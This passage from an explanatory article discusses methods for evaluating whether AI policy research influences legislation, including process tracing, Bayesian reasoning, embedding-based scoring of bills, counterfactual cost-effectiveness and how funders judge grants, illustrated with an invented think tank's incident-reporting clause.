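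Software can also compare bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University traced how legislators copy language between bills, using 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions. For the invented think tank, such a search might show that its 15-day clause had appeared in another state's bill a year before its report. It might also show that five states later copied the clause from the first law without seeing the report. Whether that counts as one success or six depends on the definition of success, so the think tank should state which definition it is using.

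### Contribution analysis and process tracing

Most policy changes happen once, with no comparison group, so evaluators have to work out the cause from evidence about the case itself. Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, starts with the steps by which the work was supposed to have an effect. Here, staff read the report, the sponsor adopts the 15-day duty, the committee keeps it and the governor signs the bill. The evaluator then gathers evidence for each step, lists rival explanations and looks for more evidence wherever the account is weak.

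Perhaps staff did read the report, but a serious incident the following month would have led to a reporting law anyway. The evaluator might conclude that the 15-day deadline probably came from the report, while the bill passed because of the incident. Contribution analysis can support that kind of conclusion, but it doesn't divide the credit into percentages.

Process tracing tests a particular explanation more strictly. The American political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test by how much the result should change people's minds.

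| Test | Example for the claim that the clause came from the report | If the evidence is there | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The sponsor's aide attended the report's launch | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | The report came out before the first draft with the 15-day duty | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | The drafter sent a colleague the report's clause with the words "use this" | Strong support | Little changes, since few people write such emails |
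| Doubly decisive | The drafter's complete file records the source of every clause | Settles it, if it names the report | Settles it, if it names another source |

Organisations often offer hoop tests, such as the order of the dates, as if they were smoking guns.

The reasoning can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

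Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% chance that the clause came from the report, or odds of 1 to 4. The evaluator then finds that the bill repeats an unusual definition from the report, and puts the chance of this at 60% if the drafter used the report and 5% if not. The repetition is 12 times as likely if the drafter used the report, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. These percentages are guesses, but writing them down lets a sceptic dispute a specific one.

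Knowing for certain that the clause came from the report wouldn't show that the report changed the policy, because the drafter might otherwise have copied a very similar clause from somewhere else.

### Scoring the proposal itself

An analyst can also examine what a proposal contains instead of tracing its influence. In July 2026, Carvão and colleagues published a tool for this that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The goals are divided into 31 weighted topics. Within safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25%, incident reporting for 15% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

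The software splits a bill into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns each passage, and the definition of each topic, into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then measures how similar the lists are and keeps the best match:

score for a topic = the highest similarity between any passage in the bill and the topic's definition

A bill therefore scores well on incident reporting if a single passage closely resembles the definition. Carvão and colleagues make clear that the score measures whether a subject is present, and can't distinguish a clause that promotes something from one that restricts it. These two invented clauses might score about the same:

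> A developer must report a serious AI incident within 15 days.

> No agency may require a developer to report a serious AI incident.

To build the instrument, Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and collected 91 model policies. Of these, 73 scored highest on the goal they were chosen to represent. This is encouraging, but the same policies had helped to shape the definitions. On average, the 20 policies chosen as models of safety and security scored slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety and security (53.3). The team sees this as a real overlap, because cybersecurity belongs to both goals. It could also mean that the instrument does not distinguish well between them.

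Carvão and colleagues also compared the instrument's scores with those of commercial language models. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the instrument gave 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 and 2.5. The instrument gives more weight to secondary subjects than Gemini does. But there is no agreed correct score, and they don't claim that their instrument is better.

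Several of the experts warned that a law's effect depends on money, enforcement and years of implementation, and one wanted a line about enforcement for every goal. A well-drafted reporting bill could score highly but never get a hearing, or it could pass but leave the agency without staff to read the reports. The instrument is better suited to comparing versions of a bill. The think tank could use it to check whether incident reporting became more or less prominent after the committee's amendments, and then read the amendments to see what they do.

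### What would have happened anyway

A project's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). When a project concerns a bill, its effect is usually a change in the bill's chance of passing. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a project costs $400,000 and a law has a 30% chance of passing without it. Each percentage point the project adds costs $400,000 if it raises the chance to 31%, but $80,000 if it raises the chance to 35%. In both cases the work would look the same from outside, with the same reports and meetings, and the law would most likely fail.

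Whether the money was well spent also depends on what the law does:

net value = change in probability × value of the law − cost

| | Chance rises from 30% to 31% | Chance rises from 30% to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per percentage point | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| The law does $100 million of good | Gain of $0.6 million | Gain of $4.6 million |
| The law does $100 million of harm | Loss of $1.4 million | Loss of $5.4 million |

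If the law is harmful, the more persuasive project does more damage. A funder who isn't sure whether the law is good can calculate how confident they need to be to fund each project. Suppose the law will do either $100 million of good or $100 million of harm. The less persuasive project is worth funding only if the chance that the law is good exceeds 70%, while 54% is enough for the more persuasive one.

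When several groups work on the same bill, each can claim credit for the whole effect. Suppose five groups each spend $400,000 and together raise the bill's chance of passing from 30% to 35%. Each then tells its donors that it raised the chance by five points, at $80,000 a point. The claims add up to 25 points, but the real gain was five, and it cost the donors $2 million in total, or $400,000 a point.

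The groups may all be telling the truth. If the coalition needed all five, so that the chance would have fallen back to 30% with any one missing, each group made a five-point difference. If any one group would have been enough, removing a single group changes nothing, so each made a difference of zero even though together they achieved five points. Dividing the credit equally gives each group one point in either case, which adds up to the correct total but doesn't show what would happen if one group closed. A donor evaluating the whole coalition should compare $2 million with five points, but one deciding whether to renew a single group's grant should ask what the other four would do without it.

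Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, because the law either passes or doesn't. An experiment would need about 33,000 bills with such a project and 33,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 31% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 35% would take about 1,400 in each group. Neither experiment is feasible, since the study of AI legislation found only 1,804 bills in more than two years. Any such estimate is therefore a judgement, and giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure.

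### Cases that the usual measures miss

Some advice never becomes public. LawAI drafts model legislation, reviews proposed policies and answers legal questions from legislative staff. Officials may accept such help only because nobody will publicize it. A group could give an independent evaluator dated copies of its advice and a full list of the officials it met. The evaluator would choose which officials to interview, because the group would tend to suggest those who liked its work. The evaluator would keep the interviews confidential and publish only a general judgement.

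Preventing a bad law is also hard to demonstrate, because success leaves no new law to point to. In 2025, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing many of their AI laws for up to ten years. LawAI argued that the proposal raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of certain budget bills. LawAI briefed congressional staff and says it became a "go-to advisor" on the subject. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

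LawAI's work is consistent with the outcome, but the Senate removed the ban through an amendment rather than because of a ruling under the Byrd Rule. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected to the ban. The memos may have given opponents better arguments or helped staff see what a late compromise would do, and interviews could establish whether they did. An evaluator who finished in July would have overstated what the opponents had won, because President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

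Long delays cause the opposite error. An evaluator who looked at Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets proposal in 2022 would have found a preprint and no bill. GovAI dates its founding to ten years ago, when the most impressive AI systems played board games and Atari, so judging it by policy uptake in its first two years would have made little sense. For early work, a funder can ask whether other specialists have tested the idea, whether anyone could now turn it into a draft policy, and whether officials know whom to call about it. These signs are weak, but they can appear before a policy window opens.

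Finally, research can influence policy without doing any good. The incident-reporting law could pass as the think tank wrote it, and developers could send 200 reports a year to an agency with one overworked analyst. The law could even do harm if developers stopped looking for incidents so that they had nothing to report. A think tank that stops measuring when the governor signs the law will count both outcomes as successes. It would learn more by asking the analyst two years later what the agency did with the reports.

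### Deciding with little evidence

Much of this research may prove useless, and results take a long time to appear, so 80,000 Hours advises people to ask others in the field which areas have the most potential. This is sensible for a newcomer, although experts who share the same assumptions can make the same mistakes.

Green-Lowe has a more immediate test for researchers who believe they are influencing policy. He asks them:

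1. Which officials have they personally spoken to this month?
2. Did any of those officials say they had changed their minds?
3. Did any promise to support, edit or introduce a law or regulation?
4. Did any agree to ask a question at a hearing, or to write to an AI developer demanding an explanation?

He thinks researchers who haven't spoken to anyone, or can't say what officials will now do differently, probably aren't having much effect. He is also unimpressed by recommendations posted on a website with no record of who downloaded them. He considers a reply to a request for information a little better, since someone at the agency must at least skim it to file it.

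The questions are useful because they are hard to answer with a list of publications. But they test advocacy more than research. CSET's researchers might have failed them in many months of 2019, and a scientist whose results other people take to Congress could fail them every month. Officials can also easily make promises they don't keep, so a researcher could list what each official promised and check after six months how many followed through. For work that isn't meant to reach officials directly, the researcher could instead name the people who are supposed to use it and ask them the same questions.

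Funders have to decide whether to support this work before most of this evidence exists. Evaluations are scarce in every field that tries to connect research with policy, and many programmes never state their aims precisely enough to compare them with the results. GovAI's spending nearly doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million. Its funders, which included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, can't have waited for proof that its research had reduced any risk.

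Coefficient Giving has described its approach as "hits-based giving". It accepts that most of its boldest grants may fail, provided that a few succeed on a large enough scale. If nine out of ten $400,000 grants achieve nothing and the tenth raises an important law's chance of passing by five percentage points, the funder has paid $800,000 per point, which may still be worth it. But a funder can also use this approach to excuse any run of failures, by saying that the next grant will be the hit.

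To avoid depending on one person's opinion, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several advisers to estimate separately how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation. A computer program then combines their estimates into suggested grants. This makes disagreements visible, but it doesn't add any evidence beyond what the advisers already have.

Funders could learn more from their own decisions by writing down predictions. For example, before a funder gives a think tank a grant to work on a reporting law, both could record how likely the law is to pass with and without the project, and what they expect to see after a year if the project is working. The outcome would help show how well they predict legislation, although it couldn't test their estimate of what would have happened without the grant. The written predictions would also make it harder for them to redefine success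 afterwards, such as by treating a single newspaper mention as the original goal.

A funder could also set aside 5% of the grant, or $20,000 in this example, for independent interviews with a dozen officials, including some who rejected the proposal. That would be worth the money only if the findings could change the next grant.
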